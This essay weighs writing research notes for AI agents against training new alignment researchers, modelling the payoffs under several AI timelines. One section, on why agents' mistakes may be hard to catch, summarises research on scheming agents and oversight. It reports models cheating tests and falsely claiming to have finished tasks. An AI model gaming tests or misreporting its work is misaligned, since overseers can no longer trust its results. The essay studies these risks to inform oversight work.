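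Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

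Nobody has published a comparable figure for alignment research. OpenAI reports that documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, but the increase came from new hires and staff who moved from other areas, so it doesn't measure how much AI added to their work.

The January forecast recommends that safety researchers build tests, write detailed research proposals, and publish their internal notes and failed experiments. The forecaster admits that some of these measures could also accidentally speed up capabilities research. Since safety research lags furthest in feedback, a text that tells agents how to recognise success should help more than another list of ideas. This is consistent with the August study, in which suggested methods produced no measurable improvement.

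### Fast and slow forecasts

Published forecasts differ by decades, partly because they concern different events. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI systems could replace the coding staff of a company building artificial general intelligence (AGI). It estimates that this requires a time horizon of 130 years, meaning that the systems could complete tasks that would take a person 130 years. The hand-off essay assumes that replacing alignment researchers requires the same time horizon, which it calls a naive assumption, and gets a date of about 2031. It predicts that AI will speed up research before then wherever researchers can split off shorter problems.

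Some of the slowest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, in both cases assuming it arrives before 2100. But by the survey's definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could do excellent alignment research long before it met that standard.

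The institute and METR asked a question closer to the researcher's. In the January forecast, specialists gave a 20% chance that AI research and development would become three times faster by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. Those figures look low given METR's finding that one company had already roughly doubled its pace, although the two measures may not be equivalent.

Mowshowitz goes much further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors, possibly less than a year away. He also gives a reason for doubt in his review of GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic had been behind OpenAI on a general index of capabilities, so some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration may come from catching up. OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points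 a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in the version that the research group Epoch AI has tracked since late 2024. The two versions use different tests, but OpenAI's rate is far less than double Epoch AI's.

The senior researcher should therefore check which kind of work a forecast covers. She can use a forecast for automated coders to estimate when agents will need less help with experiments, and a forecast for AGI to estimate, at most, when they will no longer need her judgment. Neither date is a reason to delay writing problem statements, which agents can already use.

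## What training more human researchers yields, and when

If the senior researcher spends her 500 hours supervising newcomers instead, she will wait longer for results. A newcomer takes months to produce anything useful, and may take years to learn to judge other people's research.

### One trainee, from application to independent work

A physicist who decided in the summer of 2026 to move into alignment could have applied by 6 September to MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London that matches newcomers with experienced researchers. MATS assessed applicants that month, mentors reviewed them through October, and offers went out by mid-November. If he received an offer, he would start on 19 January 2027 and finish the main programme on 10 April, according to the MATS announcement.

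Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which begins about two weeks later. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, roughly 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts got one. MATS expects fellows to work with high autonomy during the extension, which the physicist would start nearly eight months after he applied and finish between October 2027 and April 2028.

All of this assumes that he gets in the first time he applies. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made 120 offers, or about one for every 18 applicants, according to its analysis of its own selection process (MATS, 2026), which reads like an internal working paper. MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times before. Some newcomers also take a preparatory course such as ARENA, which taught machine learning skills to 26 people in London over five weeks in May and June.

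In a survey that MATS sent its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 36% of the 33 respondents from the most recent cohort had published something, compared with 73% of the 30 from the cohort before it. So a trainee who publishes at all probably does so within about a year of starting. The true rates are likely lower, because alumni chose whether to reply and the successful ones had more reason to.

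Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship supervised by its researchers. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that over 65% have published work from it. Around the start of 2026, it reported a figure of over 80% for previous cohorts. The newer figure may be lower because recent fellows haven't finished their papers, or because the programme is producing less per person as it grows.

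The senior researcher could supervise four such people in her 500 hours if each took three hours a week. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and she would also read drafts and answer messages. Over 12 weeks and a six-month extension, each fellow would need about 114 hours of her time.

### Who stays, and what a place costs

Most people who finish these programmes stay in the field. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, earlier reported 80% for pre-2025 alumni. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports over 80% for the fellowship's first cohort.

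| Programme | Length | Monthly funding for a technical fellow | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, then 6–12 months for most fellows | $6,400 stipend, up to $16,000 for computing | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field |
| Astra | About 5 months | $8,400 stipend, about $15,000 for computing | Over 80% of the first cohort work full-time in AI safety |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Stipend, plus about $15,000 for computing | Over 35% joined Anthropic to work on AI safety |

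These counts cover AI safety broadly, including policy work. In a 2024 survey, MATS listed three alumni working to make AI systems more capable, two of whom worked at least partly on pretraining at Anthropic.

None of the figures compares fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, so they don't show how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. One clue comes from the alumni survey, where 32 people said MATS had helped them gain better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills mean more or better research, but a stronger résumé may only decide which of two capable people gets a job.

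At the winter 2027 rates, three months of stipend and computing for a technical fellow cost up to $67,200, before housing, meals, travel and staff. Five months of Astra cost about $117,000, based on the stipend and computing budget in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. Kidd put the cost of each additional MATS fellow in 2026 at $40,800, but fellows' budgets have since grown. The autumn 2026 programme offered $8,000 a month for computing, half the winter 2027 limit for technical tracks.

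Total income gives a rough check on the cost per fellow. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, or roughly $104,000 for each of the 200 or so fellows MATS supports in a year. Some of that money presumably went toward extensions and later years.

Donors pay for most of this, though, and the senior researcher can't turn a fellow's stipend into more hours for writing, so the 114 hours per fellow matter more to her choice than the dollars.

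### A shortage of supervisors

In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS about whom they needed. He presents the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. The main finding is that plenty of talented juniors want to enter the field, but too few senior people can supervise them. Each senior researcher can take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops.

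Organisations therefore prefer to hire people who need almost no supervision. To find them, they rely on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidates. Some larger organisations, however, had room for more people but couldn't get the positions approved.

AI tools have raised the standard for newcomers. Interviewees reported that experienced engineers can recognise and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and build something that others must rewrite. Within two to five years (late 2027 to late 2030), organisations expect to need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with research taste, strategic judgment and the ability to direct AI systems. This fits Africa's advice to fund judgment over execution.

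MATS calls people who run experiments on an established agenda "iterators" and people who create new research paradigms "connectors". Iterators are most in demand today, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. When a reader asked, MATS hadn't formally checked how well its similar report from 2024 had held up. But according to OpenAI's figures, agents already handle most monitoring of training runs, which also suggests that connectors will become more valuable.

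This changes the value of training one more researcher. The physicist contributes his own research and later supervises others, but the field loses the research his mentor would have done in the hours she spent on him. If supervision is scarce, he may also take a mentor's time from another newcomer who would have done nearly as well, in which case the field gains only the difference between their contributions. And if he mostly learns to run experiments, demand for that skill may start falling just as he finishes his training.

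Much of the return then depends on the trainees who go on to lead research. Kidd says that 10% of pre-2025 MATS alumni founded AI safety organisations or teams. If one trainee in ten becomes a leader of this kind, someone who trains four has about a 34% chance of producing at least one. (The true chance of producing a supervisor should be higher, since people can supervise without founding anything.)

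The senior researcher also can't reliably pick that person in advance. In the MATS selection analysis, application information explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Some interviewees said that even three months of working together is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. The senior researcher might do better to start with six people for 12 weeks and continue with the best two than to commit to four from the start.

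### The case for more and larger programmes

MATS has responded to the demand by growing, and in 2026 it moved to three fellowships a year. Growth would worsen the shortage of supervisors if it only produced more beginners, but several of the newer programmes are for people who aren't beginners.

The MATS Residency, which takes its first residents in early 2027, supports up to 30 experienced researchers a year for 6 to 24 months. One track is for professors and senior industry researchers from neighbouring fields. A professor of machine learning already knows how to supervise research and mainly needs to learn about alignment, so she could relieve the shortage much sooner than the physicist. Helping one such person change fields may be a better use of the senior researcher's time than teaching several beginners.

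MATS has also added a track for founders and field-builders. Constellation runs an Astra stream for people who can take on a whole problem, found organisations and work out which threats the field should study. The interviews suggest that these people will become more valuable as agents take over experiments.

Noisy selection is another argument for expansion. If applications barely predict performance, many of the people MATS turned away would probably have done about as well as those it admitted. However, mentors rate only the people who got in, whose applications look alike because they all passed the same screening. Applications may therefore predict performance better across the whole pool than these numbers suggest. More places also require more mentors. MATS's research managers reduce that need a little by meeting most fellows weekly and helping when a project gets stuck.

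Kidd makes a broader case in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview from around the start of 2026. He compares MATS to an index fund that holds many bets because nobody knows which will succeed. His central estimate for AI that matches people in all areas was about 2033, with a 20% chance by 2028. On the central estimate, someone who finishes training in early 2028 would have about five years to work before such AI arrives.

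Kidd also thinks research that would take people decades is worth starting now, because AI systems may later finish it quickly. The better people understand a problem beforehand, the easier it will be to hand over. MATS fellows have already co-authored more than 215 papers, so training adds to the corpus that future agents will read, whereas writing a text doesn't produce new supervisors. Kidd raises money for MATS and his interviewer has donated to it, but this point doesn't depend on how good the programme is.

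### Why agents' mistakes may be hard to catch

If AI agents did most alignment research a few years from now, people would still have to decide whether to trust the results. Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026) that agents could lead people to deploy a dangerous system even without trying to deceive anyone.

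Bowkis and colleagues start from a common plan in which each generation of agents helps to study the next. The research ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of how likely the new agent is to be free of scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy the agent, and it joins the research on its successor. Bowkis and colleagues worry that this plan could fail without anyone noticing. They set aside the possibility that the agents might sabotage the work, and the possibility that they might find no solution and everyone would know it.

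The assessment depends on judgments that have no clear standard and that people get systematically wrong. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see what it does, so they test substitutes, such as its honesty in an evaluation, and must judge how well those results predict its behaviour in the world. They must also combine many findings that rest on the same assumptions.

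The combining alone can go badly wrong. Suppose a new agent is scheming, and ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 170,000. Now suppose that all ten rely on one theory of how such agents behave, that the theory has a 5% chance of being false, and that every study misses the scheming if it is. The chance of missing it is then at least 5%, although no single study has become much worse. (The figures are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues use the same case of ten papers with a shared assumption.)

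Human researchers make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why the agents' mistakes will be harder to find:

- Developers train agents on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Some mistakes won't resemble anything a person would do. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
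- Agents that share weights and training data tend to go wrong together, so agreement among them is weak evidence.
- Agents produce more work than reviewers can read carefully, and may one day rely on arguments that no person can follow.

Later experiments eventually expose most errors in physics. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment leads to deployment, so researchers may discover the error only through the disaster the assessment was supposed to rule out.

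The argument is mostly theoretical. Its figures on current models show that they cut corners on hard tasks. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But people caught those errors, so the figures can't show that agents' errors are concentrated where reviewers don't look. Evidence of that is hard to collect because reviewers would have to find the errors they usually miss.

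Some results suggest that shared weights are less of a problem than Bowkis and colleagues fear. In Zyskind's study, models caught most of their own wrong claims about earlier papers when they checked them separately, so a model can catch a mistake that it would make in another setting. However, the models could check those claims against a text, and there is no comparable way to check the claim that an honesty test predicts how a much more capable system will behave.

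### Would more reviewers be enough?

If reviewers miss too many errors, training more of them may not be enough. Bowkis and colleagues consider better selection and training of judges, tools that make review easier, and structured group deliberation, and conclude that these are "likely to be insufficient" because human judgment is itself limited.

Adding reviewers doesn't help with errors that all of them miss. If each reviewer independently notices half of all errors, five reviewers together miss about 3%. But if a fifth of the errors are of a kind no reviewer notices, and each reviewer independently catches half of the rest, five reviewers miss about 22% and fifty still miss 20%. Training agents on reviewers' approval would tend to increase the share that nobody notices.

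More reviewers can check more work, and up to a point they will catch ordinary errors that a tired colleague would miss. Reviewers from different backgrounds may also miss different things. A statistician or a security engineer might notice something that every graduate of the same fellowship overlooks, so a few recruits with unusual backgrounds could help more than a larger class of similar ones.

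Newcomers are unlikely to be good reviewers, though, if they accept AI-written code as readily as the MATS interviewees say. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's notes on a July meeting of nearly 200 people, mentions benchmarks on which models have overtaken even the expert graders.

So the paper gives little reason to train large numbers of reviewers, and more reason to train people to invent ways of checking. One approach, *scalable oversight*, breaks a judgment that people can't make reliably into smaller ones that they can. Someone would still have to answer questions such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a real one. Existing methods also rely on the smaller answers being easy to combine, but answers that share assumptions are not. The other approach is to train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones. Researchers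 would then need to predict when the skill carries over, since they can't measure this directly.

Some of the experiments that Bowkis and colleagues propose could use newcomers straight away. In one, non-experts use an oversight method to judge tasks that an expert can check, to test whether the method brings their judgments closer to the expert's. In another, one team instructs an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, also helped by agents, looks for them.

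The senior researcher's process data could also help to test agents, even if no agent ever learned from it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the drafts, meeting notes and code from a finished project and comparing how well agents and people continue it.

They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Developers would score these studies by how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from them, and reviewers could read them properly because there would be only a few. If this worked, the field might need better reviewers but not many more.

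### What a person can do that a text can't

A person working with the agents can notice mistakes that the writer of a text didn't foresee, such as when the agents are answering the wrong question. Critics noticed this kind of mistake when interpretability researchers were content to explain half of a behaviour. People aren't reliably good at this. Bowkis and colleagues list setting the direction of research among the tasks that are hard to supervise, and note that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light, without evidence for it. The case for adding people is that some of them will disagree with the agents, and with one another, for reasons the agents didn't supply.

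People can also train and vouch for other people. AI agents can already answer many of a beginner's technical questions, but an organisation short of supervisors wants someone it trusts to say whether a candidate can work alone. Ordinary academic references don't help because, according to one complaint in the MATS study, every professor calls their students brilliant. If the senior researcher supervises the physicist and judges him honestly, her reference may save an employer months of uncertainty.

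Some trained people also go on to work inside institutions. Policy staff need to know how agencies operate, when a proposal has a chance, and how to keep working with people who disagree with them. The MATS interviewees thought much of this couldn't be learned from reading alone. In 2025, alumni of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, went on to places including the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. An AI system could draft a memo for any of these offices, but it doesn't hold a post there or answer for the decision.

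AI companies have a similar gap. To build a safety technique into a product, a company has to reduce harmful behaviour without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. According to the MATS study, nobody outside the companies can study that work. Companies mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ, so a fellowship doesn't guarantee one. But a former fellow who is hired can question a safety assessment before the company acts on it. He can also add the senior researcher's note to the agents' reading list, which she can't do by posting it on her own website.

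## Comparing the two payoffs under short, middle and long timelines

The senior researcher needs a common unit to compare a text with a trainee. A *researcher-year*, the alignment research that one productive person does in a year, works for both people and AI systems. If all the world's AI agents together do as much alignment research this year as 100 such people would, they supply 100 researcher-years.

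The inputs below are illustrative. Nobody has measured most of them, and nobody can measure the decision date in advance. But they show roughly how good a text must be to beat training researchers, and which guesses most affect the answer.

### The formulas

A text is useful from publication until the reconstruction date or the decision date, whichever comes first. Add up all the AI alignment labour in that period, multiply it by the share that uses the text, and multiply again by the proportional gain in that share's output:

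W = p × g × L

The text is worth *W* = *pgL* researcher-years, where *L* is the total labour in researcher-years, *p* is the share of that labour that uses the text, and *g* is the proportional gain in the work that uses it. If agents supply 1,000 researcher-years, a tenth of that work uses the text, and the text improves it by 2%, *W* is 2 researcher-years.

For training, multiply the number of trainees by the share who become productive, by each one's output relative to an ordinary researcher's, and by the years from the end of training to the decision date:

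H = n × s × m × Y

Both formulas should count only what her 500 hours change. So *g* compares agents that have the text with agents that have only what they could find or work out without it, and *s* excludes trainees who would have become productive without her.

The two payoffs are equal when *p* × *g* = *H* / *L*. That value of *p* × *g* is the *break-even gain*, the smallest proportional improvement in AI research output that makes a text worth as much as the training it displaced. If the break-even gain is 0.1%, the text has to make AI alignment research as a whole a thousandth more productive for as long as the text stays useful.

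The total labour depends on growth. If AI labour starts at *A* researcher-years per year and grows steadily by a factor of *G* each year, then over *T* years it adds up to:

L = A × (G^T − 1) / ln G

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. Labour that starts at 100 and grows fourfold in a year adds up to 300 / ln(4) = 300 / 1.386, or about 216 researcher-years.

### Three cases

Suppose 500 hours is enough to either write one text or train two people. Half the trainees become productive, training takes a year, and the multiplier *m* is 1, so training adds one ordinary researcher from year 1 onwards. AI labour starts at 100 researcher-years per year.

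| | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in AI labour | 4× | 4× | 1.5× |
| Reconstruction date | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 10 |
| Decision date | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 15 |
| AI labour while the text is useful (researcher-years) | 216 | 4,544 | 13,975 |
| Value of training (researcher-years) | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Break-even gain | 0.46% | 0.09% | 0.10% |

To match the value of training, a text needs about five times as large an effect in the short case as in the other two. Short timelines leave a trainee little time to work and agents even less time to use the text. From the middle case to the short one, the value of training falls to a quarter, while the labour that could use the text falls to about a twentieth.

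The ranking reverses if timelines are shorter still. If the decision date comes at year 1, just as the training ends, the trainees contribute nothing and any text that helps is better. Neither option achieves much, since a text that gives a 0.1% gain would add about a fifth of a researcher-year.

Different assumptions would change all three break-even gains by the same factor. If AI labour started at 1,000 researcher-years per year, each gain would be a tenth as large. The example also assumes she spends 250 hours on each trainee, about twice what a MATS fellow would need from her. If she supervised four people and three became productive only because of her, each break-even gain would triple.

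### What a text would have to achieve

Using the invented figures from earlier, her three-page note about the failed detection method would affect about one alignment task in 800. To reach the break-even gain of 0.09% in the middle case, it would have to improve those tasks by about 70%. If the people running the agents put it on the standard reading list, it would affect one task in 260 and would need to improve those tasks by 23%. A warning about one method will rarely improve a task by even that much.

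But the note would take less than 500 hours to write. If it takes ten, it displaces only a fiftieth of the training, and a 1.4% gain on the tasks it touches would make up for that, even without the reading list. Long texts about narrow subjects are less likely to make up for the training they displace. A guide to judging success that takes all 500 hours could still do so if a tenth of all AI labour used it, since it would then need to improve that work by just under 1%.

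Experiments so far can't detect gains this small. Anthropic's August study, for example, found no benefit from human ideas in 30 runs with them and 30 without. If scores typically vary by 10% from run to run, 30 runs per group would reliably detect only gains of about 7% or more by the usual statistical standards. Detecting a 1% gain would take roughly 1,600 runs per group. The null result is evidence against large benefits from suggested methods, but a text that produced a gain well below 7% could still be worth writing.

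The gain can also be negative, because a text can mislead agents. If a text has a 60% chance of improving the work it affects by 1% and a 40% chance of making that work 1% worse, the expected gain is only 0.2%. An expert who is unsure of her advice should therefore expect a much smaller benefit than she would if she were sure it was right.

### Unfinished research agendas

Some texts give agents a new direction to pursue instead of helping with work they would have done anyway. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) argues that such texts are valuable even when people cannot expect to finish the research themselves. A future AI system could take up even a very incomplete agenda, and without one, people would have to rely more on the system's own judgment about what to study. Nesov mainly has theoretical subjects in mind, such as decision theory and agent foundations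 (the study of what it means for something to be an agent).

This argument depends heavily on *p*, because an agenda that nobody gives to agents has no effect. Nikola Jurkovic, commenting on Nesov's post, therefore advises researchers to build credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help, since AI companies' leaders may decide what the agents do. John Wentworth replies that researchers outside the companies can use publicly available models to work on their own agendas. Lucas Teixeira doubts this would be enough. He expects that once AI systems can automate research, companies will keep more of their computing power for their own projects, leaving outsiders unable to compete.

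To estimate the payoff from an agenda, the researcher could multiply the chance that someone takes it up by the share of AI labour they would then devote to it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a company with all the AI alignment labour puts 2% of it into her agenda, and that the redirected work becomes twice as valuable. The expected gain is 0.1%, just enough to beat training in the middle case. If the company has a third of the labour, the gain is about 0.03%, well short of training.

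A commenter called Charbel-Raphaël thinks short timelines do devalue such work, probably by a factor of 10. He argues that time spent on theory is taken from work on existing systems or policy, and that a fundamentally flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas among the agents that inherit it. He doesn't explain how he got the factor of 10. In the model, the break-even gain is only five times as high in the short case as in the middle case, but the model compares writing only with training. If the researcher could also do useful work directly, she should compare the agenda with that too.

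### How long the text stays useful

In the middle case, models can reconstruct the text at year 3, and the break-even gain is 0.09%. If they could do so at year 1, the break-even gain would rise to about 1.85%. If they could never do it, agents would keep using the text until the decision date, and the break-even gain would fall to about 0.005%. So the same 500 hours might need to improve AI alignment research by about 1.85% or only about 0.005%, depending only on what she writes about.

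The range is wide because AI labour grows fast. About three quarters of the labour in the first three years comes in the third year, so a text that becomes redundant a little early misses most of its potential use. Its usefulness will probably fade before the reconstruction date. If the gain halved in the third year, the text would need an initial gain of 0.14% to break even.

An explanation of published work probably belongs near the 1.85% end, while an unrecorded reason for abandoning an approach belongs much closer to the other end, as long as agents still consider that approach.

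The reconstruction date matters only for the text. A fact that models learn to work out in year 3 doesn't make the trainee less productive in year 4, unless knowing such facts was most of what he contributed. If he mainly runs experiments that agents will soon run, the estimate of his value should also end earlier. If agents can replace him at year 3, he contributes two researcher-years in the middle case, and the break-even gain is about 0.04%.

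### Weighing the three cases

The researcher doesn't know which case she is in. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* (2023) suggests a way to choose a plan under this uncertainty. Write down how likely AGI is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042, make the best plan for each date as if it were certain, and estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Then choose the plan with the largest impact after weighting it by the probability of its date. (The "~" is there because the essay also allows people to mix the plans.)

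Here the options are the same in all three cases, so she can average each one's value across them. With equal weights, training is worth an average of 6.3 researcher-years, and the labour that could use the text averages about 6,245 researcher-years. The combined break-even gain is therefore 0.10%.

The long case supplies about three quarters of both totals. Leaving it out barely changes the combined break-even gain, because the middle case happens to have nearly the same one. But if models could reconstruct the text at year 5 instead of year 10 in the long case alone, the combined figure would triple to 0.30%. Halving the time to reconstruction in the short case would leave it at 0.10%.

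Published forecasts give a less arbitrary set of weights. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates, since informed experts disagree and many are themselves very uncertain. He reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates imply a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, and 37% later. If those three periods stand for the short, middle and long cases, the combined break-even gain is still 0.10%. The periods match the cases only loosely, because the date transformative AI arrives isn't the same as the decision date. But even a 90% weight on the short case, with the rest split equally, raises the figure only to 0.16%.

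These averages treat a researcher-year as equally valuable in every case, which is doubtful because in the long case one more researcher adds to a far larger body of work. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* argues that most people should focus on short timelines because fewer others will have worked on the problem by then and the danger is greater. The commenter also expects work aimed at short timelines to be more useful if timelines turn out long than work aimed at long timelines would be if they turn out short.

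Suppose instead that adding 1% to all the alignment research done before the decision date is worth the same in each case. Counting only AI labour, that research totals about 1,100 researcher-years in the short case, 73,800 in the middle case and 107,800 in the long case, so an extra researcher-year is worth about 100 times as much in the short case as in the long one. If the three cases are equally likely, the combined break-even gain rises to 0.28%, and the short case supplies 83% of the value of training instead of 5%. Whether the short or the long case dominates therefore depends on how quickly the value of extra research falls as the total grows, which is as uncertain as the dates.

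The value of the future that alignment research protects may also depend on timelines. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares full automation of AI research and development in 2027, 2035 and 2045. Forethought estimates that, if AI systems don't take over, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, largely because a few people are less likely to seize extreme power. On the same assumption, the future in the 2035 scenario is worth 55–90% more than in the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by 2045. These estimates are rough, but the differences are small next to the hundredfold difference above, so they wouldn't change the comparison much.

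### Do longer timelines favour writing?

The 2023 proposal to save process data argued that people who expect longer timelines should be more enthusiastic about it, because they will have more time to collect the data. But longer timelines also give a trainee more time to work. Ord lists both writing a book and training promising students among projects that bring benefits only after some years.

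More time produces a larger collection, but it doesn't necessarily make each hour of collecting more valuable. The researcher could also spend another 500 hours each year training people. The argument that more time favors collecting is stronger for edit histories than for a list of failed approaches if a model needs a very large collection of edit histories before it can learn how researchers work.

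Suppose the decision date in the middle case moves from year 5 to year 10. If the reconstruction date stays at year 3, the trainee has five more years to work but the text is useful for no longer than before, so the break-even gain rises from 0.09% to 0.20%. If the reconstruction date moves to year 6, the break-even gain falls to 0.003%, because agents use the text for three more years while the AI workforce quadruples each year. By year 6, however, that workforce would be 4,096 times its original size, and it is hard to see why it still couldn't work out the text's contents on its own.

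It matters why timelines are long. If AI systems improve slowly, models will take longer to reconstruct the text, but they will also do less research with it in the meantime. These effects roughly cancel in the long case, where the break-even gain is close to that of the middle case.

The formula also leaves out that trainees may go on to train others. Forethought lists this among the ways longer timelines let a field grow its resources, and reports that effective altruism, a movement that has put many people into AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If one productive researcher led to growth of 10% a year over the 14 years of the long case, training would be worth 29 researcher-years instead of 14, and the break-even gain would be 0.21%. At 25%, training would be worth 97 researcher-years and the break-even gain would be 0.70%. The 25% rate is probably far too high for any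 one trainee, since much of a movement's growth comes from people whom that person never taught. In the short case, there would be almost no time for this growth.

The effects of texts can compound too, since agents build on one another's results. A correction that prevents an early mistake might save all the later work based on it. There is no estimate of how fast this compounding happens, so the model leaves it out and may understate the payoff from texts.

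Estimates of the value of training often rest on an unstated forecast about timelines. The discussion of *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, a study of a programme for newcomers, includes a calculation that assumes each new researcher does ten years of quality-adjusted research and costs $30,000 to produce. That gives about 333 research years per million dollars. The calculation comes with a warning that timelines matter a lot. If each researcher worked for only four years, as in the middle case, the result would be about 133, and if they worked for one year, as in the short case, it would be about 33.

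### When each person directs many agents

The training formula has so far treated the trainee as one more worker alongside the agents. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* calls this the additive model, because human and AI research add up. In its multiplicative model, people increasingly act as research managers, and progress depends on how well they direct and judge the agents' work. The essay suggests that under this model, the research experience people build up now could be worth ten times as much during the critical period. It offers no measurement to support the factor of ten, but applying it would raise the break-even gain in the middle case to 0.9%.

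The new person's effect could be larger. If 500 people direct all the AI alignment research, and output grows with the square root of their number, one more person raises output by about 0.1%. Between years 1 and 5 of the middle case, agents do about 73,600 researcher-years of work, so the new person adds about 74 researcher-years instead of 4. The text would need a gain of 1.6% to match that. About 94% of the AI labour before the decision date comes after year 3, when models no longer need the text but people may still need to direct the agents.

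But the trainee should not get credit for everything his agents produce. If he runs 50 agents that another researcher would otherwise have run, he adds only the difference in how well he runs them. Crediting him with their whole output would also count their labour twice, since it is already part of the labour that could use the text.

A reply to the essay also questions how long management will be the bottleneck. If people can't safely deploy more capable agents, understanding the research topic better won't help much, while better ways to oversee agents would help everyone's projects. This argument bears more on what trainees should study than on whether to train them, since someone who learns to design oversight methods could still have a high multiplier. The essay's defender answers that no one has a scientific way to measure the chance of catastrophe, so it is unclear how anyone would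 know that a better monitoring method had made stronger agents safe enough to use.

The multiplier may also be below 1. Another commenter says language models multiply a user's competence, which can be negative. He finds them useful only on subjects he almost understands already, because he can then recognise the convincing wrong answers that usually come first. Some junior engineers lack this understanding and accept badly designed AI-written code. A newcomer who approves bad experiments faster than anyone can correct them would make the field worse off.

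The average therefore depends on a few people. If nine in ten productive trainees have a multiplier of 1 and the tenth has 10, the average is 1.9, and the break-even gain in the middle case is about 0.17%. This supports Africa's advice to fund judgment over execution. It also makes selection more important, although applications to MATS predicted performance poorly.

### Texts that newcomers read too

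The formula for a text's value counts only its AI readers. If newcomers also read it, their extra output should be added. In the example, 500 hours of training yield one productive researcher. A text can match that through its human readers alone if their combined gain equals one researcher's output, as when 100 researchers each become 1% more productive or 20 each become 5% more productive.

This condition doesn't depend on timelines, as long as the readers start contributing when the trainee would have and keep the benefit until the decision date, because a longer period before that date helps both equally. MATS alone supports about 200 fellows a year, so a good problem statement could plausibly reach 100 readers. A record of one method's failures is less likely to reach that many, because most newcomers will never need it.

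Writing for both kinds of reader can take extra time, because newcomers need background that models already have. If she spends 50 hours adding it, she gives up a tenth of the training, so ten readers who each become 1% more productive would make up for the loss. A model could draft most of this background from her text and the papers it cites, which would reduce the time she needs.

Human readers also protect her if she guesses the reconstruction date wrong. Even if models could work out everything in her text within a year, a person who understood it would still understand it in year 4, and might need that understanding to judge whether an agent's answer made sense. A good explanation of a problem would then keep some of its value after agents no longer needed it.

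Training can also produce texts. The researcher learns from her trainees' questions what she has failed to write down, and with their consent she can record the meetings in which she answers them. As an early exercise, a trainee could write up her unpublished failures, which would teach him why the methods failed and give AI agents a record of them. She would only have to correct his draft, so the writing would take a few hours of her time instead of several hundred, though a beginner may leave out details that an expert would consider important.

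### Competition for senior time

She can also split the 500 hours between writing and training. Suppose her first 50 hours of writing, spent on unpublished failures, would improve AI alignment research by 0.02%, and the other 450, spent polishing and adding explanations, would improve it by another 0.03%. In the middle case, all 500 hours of writing would yield about 2.3 researcher-years, less than the 4 from 500 hours of training. But the first 50 hours of writing would yield 0.9 researcher-years, compared with 0.4 from 50 hours of training. Writing for 50 hours and training for 450 would therefore yield about 4.5 researcher-years, more than either activity alone.

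The same applies to training. The first few meetings with a trainee may prevent him from wasting months, while the last few may change little. A senior researcher should therefore move hours from one activity to the other until the next hour is worth about the same in both. Few people will end up spending all their hours on one activity, unless an activity needs a minimum amount of time to be useful. For example, a half-supervised trainee may never learn to work independently.

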